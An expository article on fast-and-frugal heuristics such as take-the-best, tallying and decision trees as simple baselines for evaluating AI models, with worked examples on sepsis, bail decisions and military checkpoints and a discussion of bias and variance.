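# Fast-and-frugal heuristics as a baseline for AI evaluation

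## What is being compared and how predictions are scored

Fast-and-frugal heuristics are precisely defined rules that predict an outcome from one or a few pieces of information and ignore the rest. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have studied them since the 1990s. They argue that these rules often predict new cases as well as complex statistical models do, and sometimes better. This matters for evaluating artificial intelligence (AI) because a large model's score is hard to interpret without knowing how a much simpler rule would score on the same cases.

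When a man is admitted to hospital with a heart attack, doctors must decide quickly whether his life is in danger. In *Fast and Frugal Heuristics*, Gigerenzer and Todd describe a San Diego medical centre where staff took as many as 19 measurements from each such patient. They compare this with a rule by the statistician Leo Breiman and colleagues that needs at most three questions. If the patient's systolic blood pressure is below 91, he is at high risk. Otherwise, he is at low risk if he is younger than 62.5. If he is older, the doctor classifies him by whether he has sinus tachycardia, a fast heartbeat. According to Gigerenzer and Todd, this rule classified patients more accurately than some rather complex statistical methods did.

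The same hospital could now give the whole record to a language model with billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A court has a similar choice when it must predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and so does an AI company that wants to detect users' requests for help with a weapon.

A cue is a piece of information used to predict the outcome of a case, such as blood pressure, age or heartbeat. A small statistical model such as logistic regression typically uses all the cues it is given. It learns a weight for each from past cases, adds up the weighted cues and turns the sum into a probability. It takes little computation to train, and anyone can read its weights. A large learned model has millions of parameters or more, and its makers have usually pretrained it on broad data, such as text from the internet, before applying it to the task.

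### Simple baselines, from the crudest up

A simple baseline is a small rule or model that an evaluator runs on the same cases as the larger system, for comparison. The simplest kind is a trivial rule, which ignores the details of each case. For example, a trivial rule might call every patient low-risk, or assign every patient a risk equal to the base rate, which is the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs.

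A one-cue rule predicts from a single piece of information about the case. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study in which 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right about 74% of the time on average, while the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly. The 80% figure comes from the same 60 firms, so it may overstate the ratio's accuracy if someone chose that ratio after seeing the results. In forecasting, the usual one-cue rule is the recency heuristic, which predicts that the next value will equal the last one.

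The next group of rules uses several cues and combines them crudely or not at all. Tallying counts the cues in favour and gives each the same weight. A fast-and-frugal tree, like the one for heart patients, is a short series of yes-or-no questions, each of which can end in a decision. Take-the-best decides between two cases using only the most valid cue that distinguishes them. Small statistical models are the most complex methods that still count as simple baselines.

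That last group includes models that are not fast-and-frugal heuristics. One example is a classifier that counts how often each of 20,000 words occurs in a message and has learned a weight for each word. It is tiny next to a language model, trains in moments, and makes a good simple baseline. But *Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011) defines heuristics as processes that ignore part of the information, and this classifier uses all 20,000 counts. If it matches a large model, that is evidence for small, quickly trained models, but little evidence about whether ignoring cues is wise.

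### Fitting and predicting

Fitting a model means choosing weights that reproduce known outcomes, whereas prediction is judged on cases that played no part in that choice. A model can fit well and predict badly because past cases contain accidents as well as patterns. Suppose that among 40 past patients, the three left-handed ones all died. A model that can give left-handedness a weight will fit those 40 better by doing so, but will probably do worse on the next 40. This is overfitting, and the risk rises with the number of weights and falls with the number of cases. Dawes's rule of thumb is that regression needs some 15 to 20 cases per cue before its weights predict better than equal weights. For 19 cues, that means roughly 300 to 400 patients.

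Gigerenzer's group measured the difference in a contest over 20 datasets. One task was to say which of two schools had the higher drop-out rate. Collins reports the results in a review of the group's 1999 book, *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*. When fitted to the full data, multiple regression got 77% of comparisons right and take-the-best got 75%. On new cases, regression fell to 68% and take-the-best only to 71%. Gigerenzer uses the term "less-is-more effect" for cases like this, in which less information gives better predictions on new data.

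The conditions favored take-the-best. Only two of the datasets had more than 100 cases, many had between 10 and 30, and regression received only the direction of each cue. When regression could use the actual quantities, it tied with take-the-best at 76%. Bayesian networks, which are more complex models that represent how cues depend on one another, beat take-the-best by three percentage points.

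An out-of-sample test uses new cases from the same population as the training cases. *The rationality wars* (Gigerenzer, 2024) describes the usual procedure of calibrating a model on one part of the data and testing it on the other. An out-of-population test uses new cases from a different time, place or source. For example, a model trained on patients in San Diego might be tested on patients in another city ten years later. The out-of-population test is harder and often closer to what the model's users will face. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) warns that populations change faster than people update their rules, and that medical risk scores can stay in use unchanged for decades although they stop working within years.

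### The scores

Most of the common scores for yes-or-no predictions are calculated from a table of counts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will come to harm. A classifier flags 150 patients, 80 of them correctly, so it misses 20 and raises 70 false alarms. The first six rows below use these numbers.

| Score | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all cases the classifier gets right | (80 + 830) / 1,000 = 91% |
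| Miss rate | Share of harmful cases it fails to flag | 20 / 100 = 20% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of harmless cases it flags | 70 / 900 = 7.8% |
| Precision | Share of its flags that are right | 80 / 150 = 53% |
| Recall | Share of harmful cases it flags | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR / (P + R) | 2 × 0.533 × 0.8 / 1.333 = 0.64 |
| AUC (area under the curve) | Chance that a random harmful case gets a higher risk score than a random harmless one, with ties counting half | Harmful cases score 0.9 and 0.4, harmless ones 0.5 and 0.2: three of four pairs are in the right order, so 0.75 |
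| Mean absolute error | Average gap between a forecast number and the actual one | Forecasts of 100 and 120 admissions, actual figures 110 and 115: (10 + 5) / 2 = 7.5 |
| Brier score | Average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not | A forecast of 0.8 costs 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies | The model gives 50 patients a 20% risk: if 10 come to harm it is well calibrated, if 20 do its forecasts are too low |

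Lower is better for the miss rate, the false-alarm rate, the mean absolute error and the Brier score.

Trivial rules score very well on some of these measures. A rule that labels all 1,000 patients safe is right about 900 of them, so its accuracy is 90%, one point below the classifier's, but its recall is zero. A rule that gives every patient a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.09, but its AUC is 0.5 because it ranks no patient above another. A Brier score of 0.09 may be excellent or worthless, depending on the base rate, so skill scores divide a model's error by the baseline's.

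Precision is just as sensitive to the base rate. If only 100 in 100,000 patients came to harm, the same classifier, with the same miss and false-alarm rates, would produce 80 correct flags and about 7,770 false alarms, and its precision would drop from 53% to 1%. An AI company looking for rare dangerous messages among ordinary ones faces the same problem. AUC does not change with the base rate, but because it covers every possible flagging threshold at once, it can hide poor performance at the one threshold the company will use.

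### Formulas against experts

Researchers were testing expert judgement against simple formulas before computers existed. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois parolees on 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and work history, giving each factor a zero or a one and adding them up. Recht reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Prison psychiatrists also judged parolees, and accounts differ on how well they did. Recht reports that Burgess's score did at least as well as two psychiatrists throughout. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the score at predicting success and far worse at predicting failure.

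The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 such comparisons in his 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked whether a clinician or a formula based on past frequencies predicts better, given fixed data about a person and a short list of possible outcomes. The formula equalled or beat the clinician in essentially all of them. By 1996 Grove and Meehl had counted 136 studies, of which 64 favoured the formula, 64 came out about even and 8 favoured the clinician. In most of those 8, the clinician had more information than the formula. Behavioral Scientist's *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart* emphasises that many of the early formulas were simple tallies. But Grove and Meehl also found that weighted regression did better than unweighted sums, which counts against reading this literature as a case for crude formulas.

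Recht thinks the scoring almost by itself decides whether clinicians or formulas win. If a share q of the people with the same data reoffend, and a forecaster gives each of them the probability p of reoffending, the group's average Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. So if the future resembles the past, the best possible forecast is the group's past rate, which is what a formula looks up. Meehl's own counterexample was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg, which a clinician would notice. Meehl answered that one should then count how often clinicians are right when they claim to have noticed such a thing.

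Dawes then asked how good the formula has to be. He called a linear model "proper" if its weights were optimised on data and "improper" if they were set by intuition, at random or all equal. He put the cues on a common scale, chose the direction of each by common sense and weighted them equally. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, equal weights predicted better than regression on cases not used for fitting. At the University of Oregon, for example, equal-weight predictions correlated 0.48 with later ratings of graduate students, against 0.38 for regression and 0.19 for the admissions committee. Regression predicted better in the fourth study, which had 861 psychiatric patients and 11 test scores, or 78 patients per cue. Two of the other three studies had nine students per cue, so the advantage of equal weights seems to reflect small samples at least as much as simplicity.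 Dawes still thought experts were needed to choose the cues and judge which direction each one points.

*The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) recounts one of his more playful rules, which predicts a couple's happiness from how often they make love minus how often they fight. It sorted 40 of 42 couples correctly.

### Two meanings of "heuristic"

Gigerenzer's programme builds on the work of Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who held that decision-makers have limited time, knowledge and computing power, and so look for an option that is good enough. Simon called this bounded rationality. He thought behaviour depends on both the mind and the structure of the environment, which he compared to the two blades of a pair of scissors. Gigerenzer focuses on the environment's role by studying which rule suits which environment, and he calls this ecological rationality.

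Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, turned Simon's idea into a contest between methods for judging which of two German cities has more inhabitants. The methods judged all 3,403 pairs of 83 cities, using cues such as whether a city has a top-division football team. Averaged over many levels of simulated knowledge, take-the-best was right in 65.8% of cases, regression in 65.7% and tallying in 65.6%. Take-the-best was therefore about as accurate as the other two methods, even though it stops at the first useful cue. But this was a test of fitting, because the regression weights and the validities used to rank the cues came from the same cities used in the test. It didn't show how either method would do on new cities. The 1996 paper treated tallying as an opponent of take-the-best because tallying looks at every cue, but it is now usually considered a heuristic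 because it gives every cue the same weight.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had made the word "heuristic" famous in 1974 in a different sense. Their heuristics are mental shortcuts such as anchoring, in which people start from some number, often an irrelevant one, and adjust too little. They granted that shortcuts usually serve people well, but their research concentrated on the systematic errors. Gigerenzer objects that labels like "anchoring" never specify the process, so nobody can work out in advance what they predict. He calls himself a contestant in this dispute, so his account of the other side deserves some caution. Still, only his sense of the word works for a baseline, because an evaluator can run take-the-best on a thousand cases and count the errors, but can't do that with "anchoring".

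*Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004) raises the question of how people's simple heuristics can be so good if formulas beat experts so reliably. Part of the answer may be that people, unlike machines, apply their rules inconsistently. The discussion below covers rules that someone has written down and runs mechanically, whether or not people also use them in their heads.

There are three positions on what such a rule should do with weak cues. Gigerenzer and his colleagues hold that ignoring them can improve predictions when the world is uncertain. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) write in *Homo Heuristicus* that a biased mind "can handle uncertainty more efficiently and robustly" than an unbiased one that uses more resources. Many statisticians answer that weak cues still carry some information and should get a small weight, which regularisation achieves by shrinking a model's weights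 towards zero or towards each other. Defenders of large pretrained models hold that the problem has largely gone, because a model that has already learned from vast amounts of other data doesn't have to estimate everything from a few dozen cases.

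## How fast-and-frugal heuristics make a prediction

*Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics* (Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer, 2022) describes a fast-and-frugal heuristic as three exact rules. The search rule sets the order in which to look up the cues, the stopping rule determines when the search ends, and the decision rule turns the findings into a prediction. A programmer could write any such heuristic in a few lines of code. A one-cue heuristic, such as the recency heuristic, hardly needs a search rule or a stopping rule.

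| Rule | Search | Stopping | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | Look up the cues in order of validity, best first | Stop at the first cue on which the two cases differ | Choose the case that this cue favours; if no cue differs, guess |
| Tallying | Look up all the cues, in any order | Stop when no cues are left | Choose the case with more cues in its favour, or flag a single case if its count reaches a threshold |
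| Fast-and-frugal tree | Ask about the cues in a fixed order | Stop at the first answer that leads to an exit | Give the classification at that exit |

Take-the-best needs two cases to compare, a tree classifies one at a time, and tallying can do either.

A heuristic's instructions can be no more exact than the cues they use. The historian Allan Lichtman forecasts American presidential elections by tallying 13 true-or-false statements, and predicts that the party in the White House will lose if six or more are false. Anyone can check whether that party's candidate is the sitting president, but whether the candidate is charismatic is a matter of judgement, so two people could use the same statements and get different forecasts.

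### Three rules and twelve patients

Doctors use a score called qSOFA (quick Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) to spot infected patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It is a tallying rule that gives one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion, and classifies patients with two or more points as high risk. The twelve patients below are invented.

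| Patient | Fast breathing | Low blood pressure | Confusion | Became critically ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cara | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dev | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eva | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Finn | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gita | No | Yes | No | No |
| Hugo | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Iris | Yes | No | No | No |
| Jon, Kim and Leo | No | No | No | No |

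Take-the-best needs its cues ranked by validity before it can run. The validity of a cue is v = C / (C + W), where C is the number of correct inferences and W the number of wrong ones among the pairs that the cue separates. Five patients became critically ill and seven did not, which makes 35 pairs with different outcomes. Confusion separates 20 of these pairs. In 18 of them, the confused patient became critically ill, so confusion has a validity of 18/20, or 0.90. Low blood pressure gets 15 of 19 right (0.79) and fast breathing 12 of 18 (0.67). Pairs that a cue does not separate don't count, so a cue that separates only one pair and gets it right has perfect validity, even though it is almost never useful.

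Take-the-best and tallying give different answers for Ben and Finn. Take-the-best starts with confusion. Only Ben is confused, so it picks him as the patient in more danger without checking Finn's blood pressure or breathing. Tallying gives Finn two points and Ben one, so it picks Finn. Ben also has too few points for qSOFA to flag him. He did become critically ill, but the patients are made up, so his case doesn't show which rule is better.

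If two patients match on confusion, as Ada and Hugo do, take-the-best compares their blood pressure next. Over the 35 pairs, it looks up an average of 1.6 cues per pair and has to guess twice. Tallying looks up all three cues for every pair and still ties on eight of them.

Take-the-best and tallying can both be written as weighted sums. Take-the-best makes the same choices as a score with four points for confusion, two for low blood pressure and one for fast breathing. Each weight is larger than the sum of the later ones, so the later cues can't override an earlier one. Tallying gives each cue one point, and regression can give them any weights.

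Researchers have tried other versions of take-the-best. Wang and colleagues report that searching the cues in a different order, such as at random or starting with the cue that settled the last comparison, rarely improves its predictions. Waiting until two cues favour the same case tends to work better if the cues are about equally good. Another version, for numerical cues, stops only if the two cases differ by more than some threshold. In a test on 39 real-world datasets, the best threshold overall was zero, which means that any difference settles the comparison.

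### Building a tree

Every question in a fast-and-frugal tree has one exit, except the last, which has two, so a tree with three cues has four exits. The person building the tree has to order the cues, choose the exits and set a cutoff for any numeric cue, such as the blood pressure of 91 in the San Diego tree. Wang and colleagues note that there is little research on cutoffs and that people often set them by convention or experience.

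The recommended order ranks each cue by how well it predicts on its own. In the invented table, ranking by validity puts confusion first, then low blood pressure, then fast breathing. A more ambitious method would choose the second cue by how well it predicts among the patients left after the first question. Eight patients are not confused, and among them fast breathing has a validity of 1 and low blood pressure only 0.67, so this method would swap the two cues. But the swap depends on just two critically ill patients, Cara and Eva. Ranking cues separately avoids having to estimate, from so few cases, how they depend on one another.

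The exits decide how cautious the tree is. At each question before the last, the builder can let a "yes" leave the tree with a flag or let a "no" leave it with an all-clear. With m cues there are 2^(m−1) ways to do this, so three cues in a fixed order allow four exit patterns. From most to least cautious, they are:

| Patients the tree flags | Exit at confusion | Exit at low blood pressure | Missed, of 5 | False alarms, of 7 |
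|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with at least one sign | Yes: flag | Yes: flag | 0 | 4 |
| Anyone with confusion, or with both other signs | Yes: flag | No: clear | 1 | 2 |
| Anyone with confusion and at least one other sign | No: clear | Yes: flag | 3 | 1 |
| Only those with all three signs | No: clear | No: clear | 4 | 0 |

In every pattern, the final question about fast breathing flags those who answer "yes" and clears the rest.

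Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer (2011), in *A Signal-Detection Analysis of Fast-and-Frugal Trees*, connected these patterns to signal-detection theory, which studies where to set the threshold for an alarm when real signals and noise look alike. They proved that, other things equal, moving a flagging exit earlier has the same effect as lowering the threshold: the tree misses fewer real signals and raises more false alarms. In their simulations, cautious trees brought more net benefit when a miss was worse than a false alarm, and less cautious trees did when a false alarm was worse. The builder therefore needs to know how bad each error is, which can't be learned from data on the cues.

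With only three cues, trees and tallies are similar. The most cautious tree flags the same patients as a tally with a threshold of one, and the least cautious matches a tally with a threshold of three. The tree that flags patients who are confused or have both other signs agrees with qSOFA on seven of the eight possible combinations of signs. They disagree only about patients who, like Ben, are confused and have no other sign. On the invented patients, both raise two false alarms, but qSOFA misses two patients and this tree misses one. The choice of exits or threshold matters more here than the choice between a tree and a tally.

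### Predicting magistrates' bail decisions

Magistrates in England decide whether defendants go free without conditions while they await trial. The law lists things to consider, such as the seriousness of the offence, the defendant's community ties and the strength of the prosecution's case, but it doesn't specify how to combine them. In *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, Dhami (2003) tested whether a simple rule or a weighted model predicts these decisions better.

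*Decoding human behavior with big data?* (Katsikopoulos and Canellas, 2022) describes how Dhami observed several hundred hearings in two London courts and ran many out-of-sample tests, each time holding back half of the cases. Weighted models with 25 features predicted 79% of the decisions in the unseen half, while rules with three cues predicted 89%. The cues in one of these rules are whether the prosecution opposed bail, whether the police had imposed conditions and whether a previous court had done so. If any answer is yes, the rule predicts that the magistrates will refuse unconditional bail; otherwise, it predicts that they will grant it. If refusing bail counts as the flag, this is the most cautious of the four exit patterns.

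The 89% measures how well the rule predicts magistrates' decisions, not how well it predicts who reoffends or fails to appear in court. According to Katsikopoulos and Canellas, English legal institutions don't collect statistics on magistrates' errors, and nobody can find out what a jailed defendant would have done if free. All three cues are decisions by other people. Dhami concluded that the magistrates were "passing the buck", and found that the earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case. Katsikopoulos and Canellas suspect that magistrates are protecting themselves, because they can be blamed for what a released defendant does but not for jailing someone who would have caused no trouble. A large model that learned to imitate these magistrates with 89% accuracy would predict their decisions no better than the three-cue rule, and it could inherit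 their faults.

The simple rule's ten-point lead over the weighted model is also less secure than it looks. The psychologist Arndt Bröder objected that in this line of research the number of cues could vary in the simple rule, whereas the weighted model had to use all of them. Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, removed this advantage in a similar study. They used 639 case files from two Israeli traffic judges to predict whether each sentence fell into the harsher half. When the number of cues could vary in both kinds of model, the weighted model was slightly but not significantly more accurate. Neither model predicted these judges well, and the simple rule was right on about 60% of new cases, where guessing would get 50%. However, the simple rule used fewer than two cues on average, while the weighted model used between six and nine.

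They also showed how much a rule's accuracy can depend on the wording of its questions. Suppose a court punishes 300 of 400 men harshly, and 90 of 100 women. Dhami's method would ask whether the defendant is a man, because more men than women received harsh sentences. Asking whether the defendant is a woman settles fewer cases but is right 90% of the time instead of 75%. Wording the questions the second way raised the simple rule's accuracy on the traffic cases from 57% to 61%. Even a rule with two cues requires choices like this, and someone who wants a large model to look good could deliberately choose the less accurate wording for the rule.

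### A tree for military checkpoints

The bail rule describes what people already do, whereas *On the role of psychological heuristics in operational research* (Keller and Katsikopoulos, 2016) proposes a tree that soldiers should use. When a vehicle approaches a checkpoint, convoy or patrol, soldiers have seconds to judge whether the driver is a suicide attacker. NATO's guidelines listed steps from shouting to shooting to kill, with almost no guidance on when to move from one to the next. Soldiers in Afghanistan relied on whether the vehicle complied by slowing down, stopping or moving out of the way.

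The tree begins with the number of people in the vehicle. If there is more than one, it classifies the vehicle as harmless. If the driver is alone and doesn't comply, it classifies the vehicle as hostile. If the driver is alone and complies, it checks for further signs of threat, such as a match with an intelligence report about a suicide vehicle, and classifies the vehicle as hostile only if there are any. Keller and Katsikopoulos built the tree from military literature and from interviews with German instructors and soldiers with combat experience. All the experts agreed that having several occupants was a good sign that they were civilians, since commanders value attackers too much to send two in one car.

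Keller and Katsikopoulos then applied the tree to 1,060 incident reports from Afghanistan, dated 2004 to 2009 and published by WikiLeaks. In 1,053 of the incidents the occupants were harmless, and soldiers killed or injured 204 civilians. The other seven were successful suicide attacks. The tree would have flagged 78 of the harmless vehicles: 74 lone drivers who did not comply and four who complied but showed other signs of threat. Keller and Katsikopoulos counted each of these as one civilian casualty and assumed that nobody in the other vehicles would have been harmed. Under these assumptions, civilian casualties would have fallen from 204 to 78, a drop of more than 60%.

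The whole reduction comes from vehicles with several occupants, where the soldiers had killed or injured 183 people and the tree flags nobody. Among lone drivers who did not comply, the casualty count rises from 10 to 74. The estimate for lone drivers is too pessimistic, because soldiers would hardly shoot everyone the tree flagged. The estimate for the other vehicles is probably too optimistic, because it assumes soldiers would always hold fire while a car with several occupants kept coming at them. A bigger problem is that the estimate covers only false alarms. By the same arithmetic, a rule that called every vehicle harmless would cut civilian casualties to zero, but it would let every attacker through.

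All seven attackers were alone, so the tree would not have cleared any of them at its first question. But the reports of the attacks don't record whether the drivers complied or showed other signs of threat, so we can't calculate how many the tree would have missed. Keller and Katsikopoulos acknowledge this, but think the tree would probably have made soldiers safer. The reports do show that the tree needs little information. It classified 84% of the harmless vehicles on the first cue and used 1.2 cues on average.

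### Four tests of transparency

Supporters of these rules value their transparency as well as their accuracy. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, call a model transparent to a group of users if they can understand, memorise, teach and apply it. The checkpoint tree should meet all four criteria for soldiers, who could learn its three questions in a minute and teach them to the next unit. Almost no one could memorise a weighted model with 25 features. People can apply a language model by typing in a question, but they can't memorise its billions of parameters or teach a colleague to do the calculation.

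Whether a model meets this definition of transparency depends on who uses it. In the same reply, Katsikopoulos and colleagues object to a claim that simple models of epidemics are transparent, because a model that researchers find easy may baffle the public. Small statistical models have this problem too. Katsikopoulos and colleagues' original article, *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (2022), cites one study in which economists misinterpreted regression weights and another in which physicians rejected such models because they did not understand them. An evaluator who wants a transparent baseline would therefore have to test it on the people who will use it.

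A transparent rule can still be a bad one. The bail rule passes all four tests, so it is easy to see that none of its questions is about the defendant. Transparency can also help attackers. Keller and Katsikopoulos point out that they could get past the checkpoint tree by putting a second person in the car.

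## Gigerenzer's case that ignoring information can reduce error

Fast-and-frugal heuristics ignore most of what someone could find out about a case. Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that using more information usually makes predictions worse beyond some point, even if gathering and processing it took no time or money. This is a stronger claim than the usual defence of these heuristics, which is that the effort they save can justify somewhat worse predictions. Gigerenzer and Brighton call that defence the accuracy-effort trade-off. The stronger claim matters for AI evaluation because a rule that anyone can check is still of little use as a baseline if it predicts badly.

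Few decision theorists expected that ignoring information could reduce error. Keeney and Raiffa wrote in 1993 that rules like take-the-best, which decide on the first cue that differs between the options, "will rarely pass a test of reasonableness", but they didn't run such a test.

The argument has four premises. First, any method that learns from past cases makes some errors because those cases happened to be unrepresentative, and the more it estimates from them, the more of these errors it makes. Second, these errors matter most when past cases are few or outcomes are noisy. Third, ignoring cues often does little further harm, because they would seldom have changed the answer. Fourth, small samples, noisy outcomes and cues that seldom change the answer are common in real life. If all four are true, simple rules will often predict as well as complex methods, and sometimes better.

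### Bias, variance and noise

The first two premises rest on a standard result in statistics:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Suppose a researcher drew many samples of 30 patients from the same population and fitted the same kind of model to each. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average of these models. Variance is how much the models scatter around that average. Noise is the part of the outcome that no model could predict from the cues. In practice the researcher has only one sample and so only one model, which may be far from the average. A method with no bias can therefore still predict badly from a single sample.

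The formula is exact for squared errors in predicting numbers. For right-or-wrong choices, such as which of two cities is larger, the terms don't simply add up, but the same factors still affect the error.

Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate the formula with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted polynomials of increasing degree, which can bend more times, to random samples of 30 days. Each extra degree brought the curve closer to the sampled days, but the error on the other days of the year fell at first and then rose, and was lowest at degree four. They also invented a climate whose true curve had degree three. A degree-two curve is biased because it can't match the true curve however much data there is, while a degree-ten curve can match it and has no bias. With 30 noisy observations, the degree-two curve still predicted better, because the degree-ten curve changed so much from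 sample to sample.

### Whether to use one weak cue

The same trade-off applies to a single cue. Suppose an outcome equals 0.2 times a cue plus noise. The cue is standardised to have an average of zero and a variance of one, and the noise also has a variance of one. A forecaster who doesn't know the weight of 0.2 can either estimate it from n past cases or ignore the cue.

Regression estimates the weight without bias, but the estimate varies from sample to sample with a variance of about 1/n, which adds about 1/n to the expected squared error of each prediction. Ignoring the cue gives it a weight of zero, which never varies but is always wrong by 0.2, and this adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the expected squared error.

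| Past cases | Error added by estimating the weight | Error added by ignoring the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The forecaster should ignore the cue with 10 cases but use it with 100. With 10 cases, the typical error in the estimated weight, about 0.32, is larger than the weight itself, and roughly one sample in four would give the cue the wrong sign.

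In general, ignoring a cue is better if the number of cases, n, is smaller than the noise variance divided by the squared weight. With a weight of 0.2, doubling the noise variance from 1 to 2 would move the tie to 50 cases. With a noise variance of 1 and a weight of 0.5, the tie would be at four cases, so a strong cue is worth using after only a few cases.

Overlap between cues also matters. Suppose the forecaster already uses another cue whose correlation with the weak one is 0.8. That cue carries most of the same information, so ignoring the weak cue adds only about 0.014, and the tie moves from 25 cases to about 70. This fits what Wang and colleagues report from several studies, that take-the-best does better relative to other models the more its cues overlap.

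Tallying keeps the cue but doesn't estimate its weight. If the forecaster assumed a weight of 0.3, the assumption would be off by 0.1 and would add 0.01 to the error. Estimating the weight would be better only with more than 100 cases. Below that number, a rough guess can beat a careful estimate, provided that the guess has the right sign and is about the right size.

The example also shows that the gain from ignoring a cue can be small. The noise contributes 1 to the error whatever the forecaster does, so with 10 cases the total is 1.10 for estimating and 1.04 for ignoring, a difference of about 5%. A forecaster with 10 cases also can't know that the true weight is 0.2 and not 0.5, so the decision to ignore the cue has to rest on something else, such as experience with similar problems. Gigerenzer and Brighton accept this and describe every method of learning from data, including heuristics,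 as a bet on what the environment is like. The forecaster could also use the cue with a reduced weight, as many statisticians recommend.

### When ignored cues would not have changed the answer

Lower variance helps little if it comes with a large bias. Researchers have therefore looked for conditions under which take-the-best has no more bias than a linear model, which adds up weighted cues, and have found three.

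One condition is that the cues are yes-or-no and their weights are non-compensatory, meaning each weight is larger than the sum of those after it. The weights of 4, 2 and 1 that reproduced take-the-best's choices in the sepsis example have this property, as do weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. With weights of 5, 4, 2 and 1, later cues can outweigh the first, because 4 + 2 is more than 5.

One case dominates another if it is at least as high on every cue and higher on at least one. Among the twelve invented patients, Ada has all three signs of sepsis and Ben has only confusion, so Ada dominates Ben. Any linear model in which every sign points towards danger will pick Ada, whatever the size of its weights, and so will take-the-best and tallying.

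Cumulative dominance requires knowing the order of the weights but not their size. Dev has confusion and low blood pressure, while Cara has low blood pressure and fast breathing. Neither dominates the other. But if confusion has the largest weight and fast breathing the smallest, we can keep a running count of each patient's signs in that order. Dev's count goes 1, 2, 2 and Cara's goes 0, 1, 2. Dev is never behind and is sometimes ahead, so every linear model with this order of weights will pick him. The reason is that a weighted sum of differences d₁, d₂ and d₃ can also be written as

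(w₁ − w₂)d₁ + (w₂ − w₃)(d₁ + d₂) + w₃(d₁ + d₂ + d₃)

If the weights are positive and get smaller, nothing in this sum can be negative as long as the running differences aren't.

Ben and Finn, on whom take-the-best and tallying disagreed, meet neither condition. Ben's running count is 1, 1, 1 and Finn's is 0, 1, 2. A linear model picks Ben if the weight of confusion exceeds the sum of the other two weights, and Finn if it is less than that sum. The choice of weights matters only for pairs like this.

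In *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* (2013), the computer scientist Şimşek measured how common these conditions are in 51 real datasets from fields such as medicine, sport and economics. Each dataset had between 12 and 601 cases and between 3 and 21 cues. For each one, she fitted a linear model and tested it on pairs of cases not used in the fitting. She did this once with the cues as recorded and once with each numeric cue split at its median into a yes-or-no cue. The first three rows give the median share of pairs across the datasets.

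| | Cues as recorded | Yes-or-no cues |
|---|---|---|
| One case dominates the other, or the two are equivalent | 16% | 54% |
| The same for cumulative dominance | 62% | 89% |
| The first cue that differs gives the same answer as the whole linear model | 85% | 96% |
| Average accuracy of the linear model | 79% | 74% |

Strictly non-compensatory weights were rare. With yes-or-no cues, they appeared in 17% of the fitted models on average, and in 32 of the 51 datasets they almost never appeared. Yet the first cue that differed usually gave the same answer as the full weighted sum. With weights of 5, 4, 2 and 1, for example, the other cues reverse the first only if the second and third both point the other way and the fourth does not point the same way as the first. If the cues are independent and each is present in half of the cases, this happens in only about 5% of the pairs that differ on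 the first cue. Wang and colleagues report slightly higher agreement than Şimşek does, with a median of 90% for cues as recorded and 97% for yes-or-no cues.

The first-cue rule, which decides on the first cue that differs, achieved a median of 96% of the linear model's accuracy with cues as recorded and almost 100% with yes-or-no cues. Across datasets, it ranged from about half as accurate as the linear model to about 10% more accurate.

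These figures have two limitations. First, the first-cue rule took the order and direction of its cues from the fitted linear model, whereas take-the-best has to find its own. Şimşek says her results show only that heuristics can succeed in this way, not that they will. Second, the agreement was almost perfect for yes-or-no cues, but converting the cues to that form lowered the linear model's own accuracy from 79% to 74%. An evaluator who converts every number to a yes or no before comparing a heuristic with regression is therefore using a weakened regression.

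### Learning the order of the cues

Take-the-best can have the same bias as a linear model and still predict less accurately, because it has to learn the order of its cues from data and so also has variance. Wang and colleagues are therefore wrong to conclude that equal bias guarantees it will predict at least as accurately. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015), in *The bias bias*, argue that much of the earlier research on heuristics, including research by their own colleagues, explained when take-the-best has little bias but neglected variance.

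They compare take-the-best with a "greedy" version, which ranks each cue by its validity among the pairs that earlier cues did not decide. This is the method that would have swapped blood pressure and breathing in the sepsis example. The two versions have the same form and the same number of things to learn, and the greedy version always fits past data at least as well. So if take-the-best predicts better, that can't be because it is a simpler kind of model.

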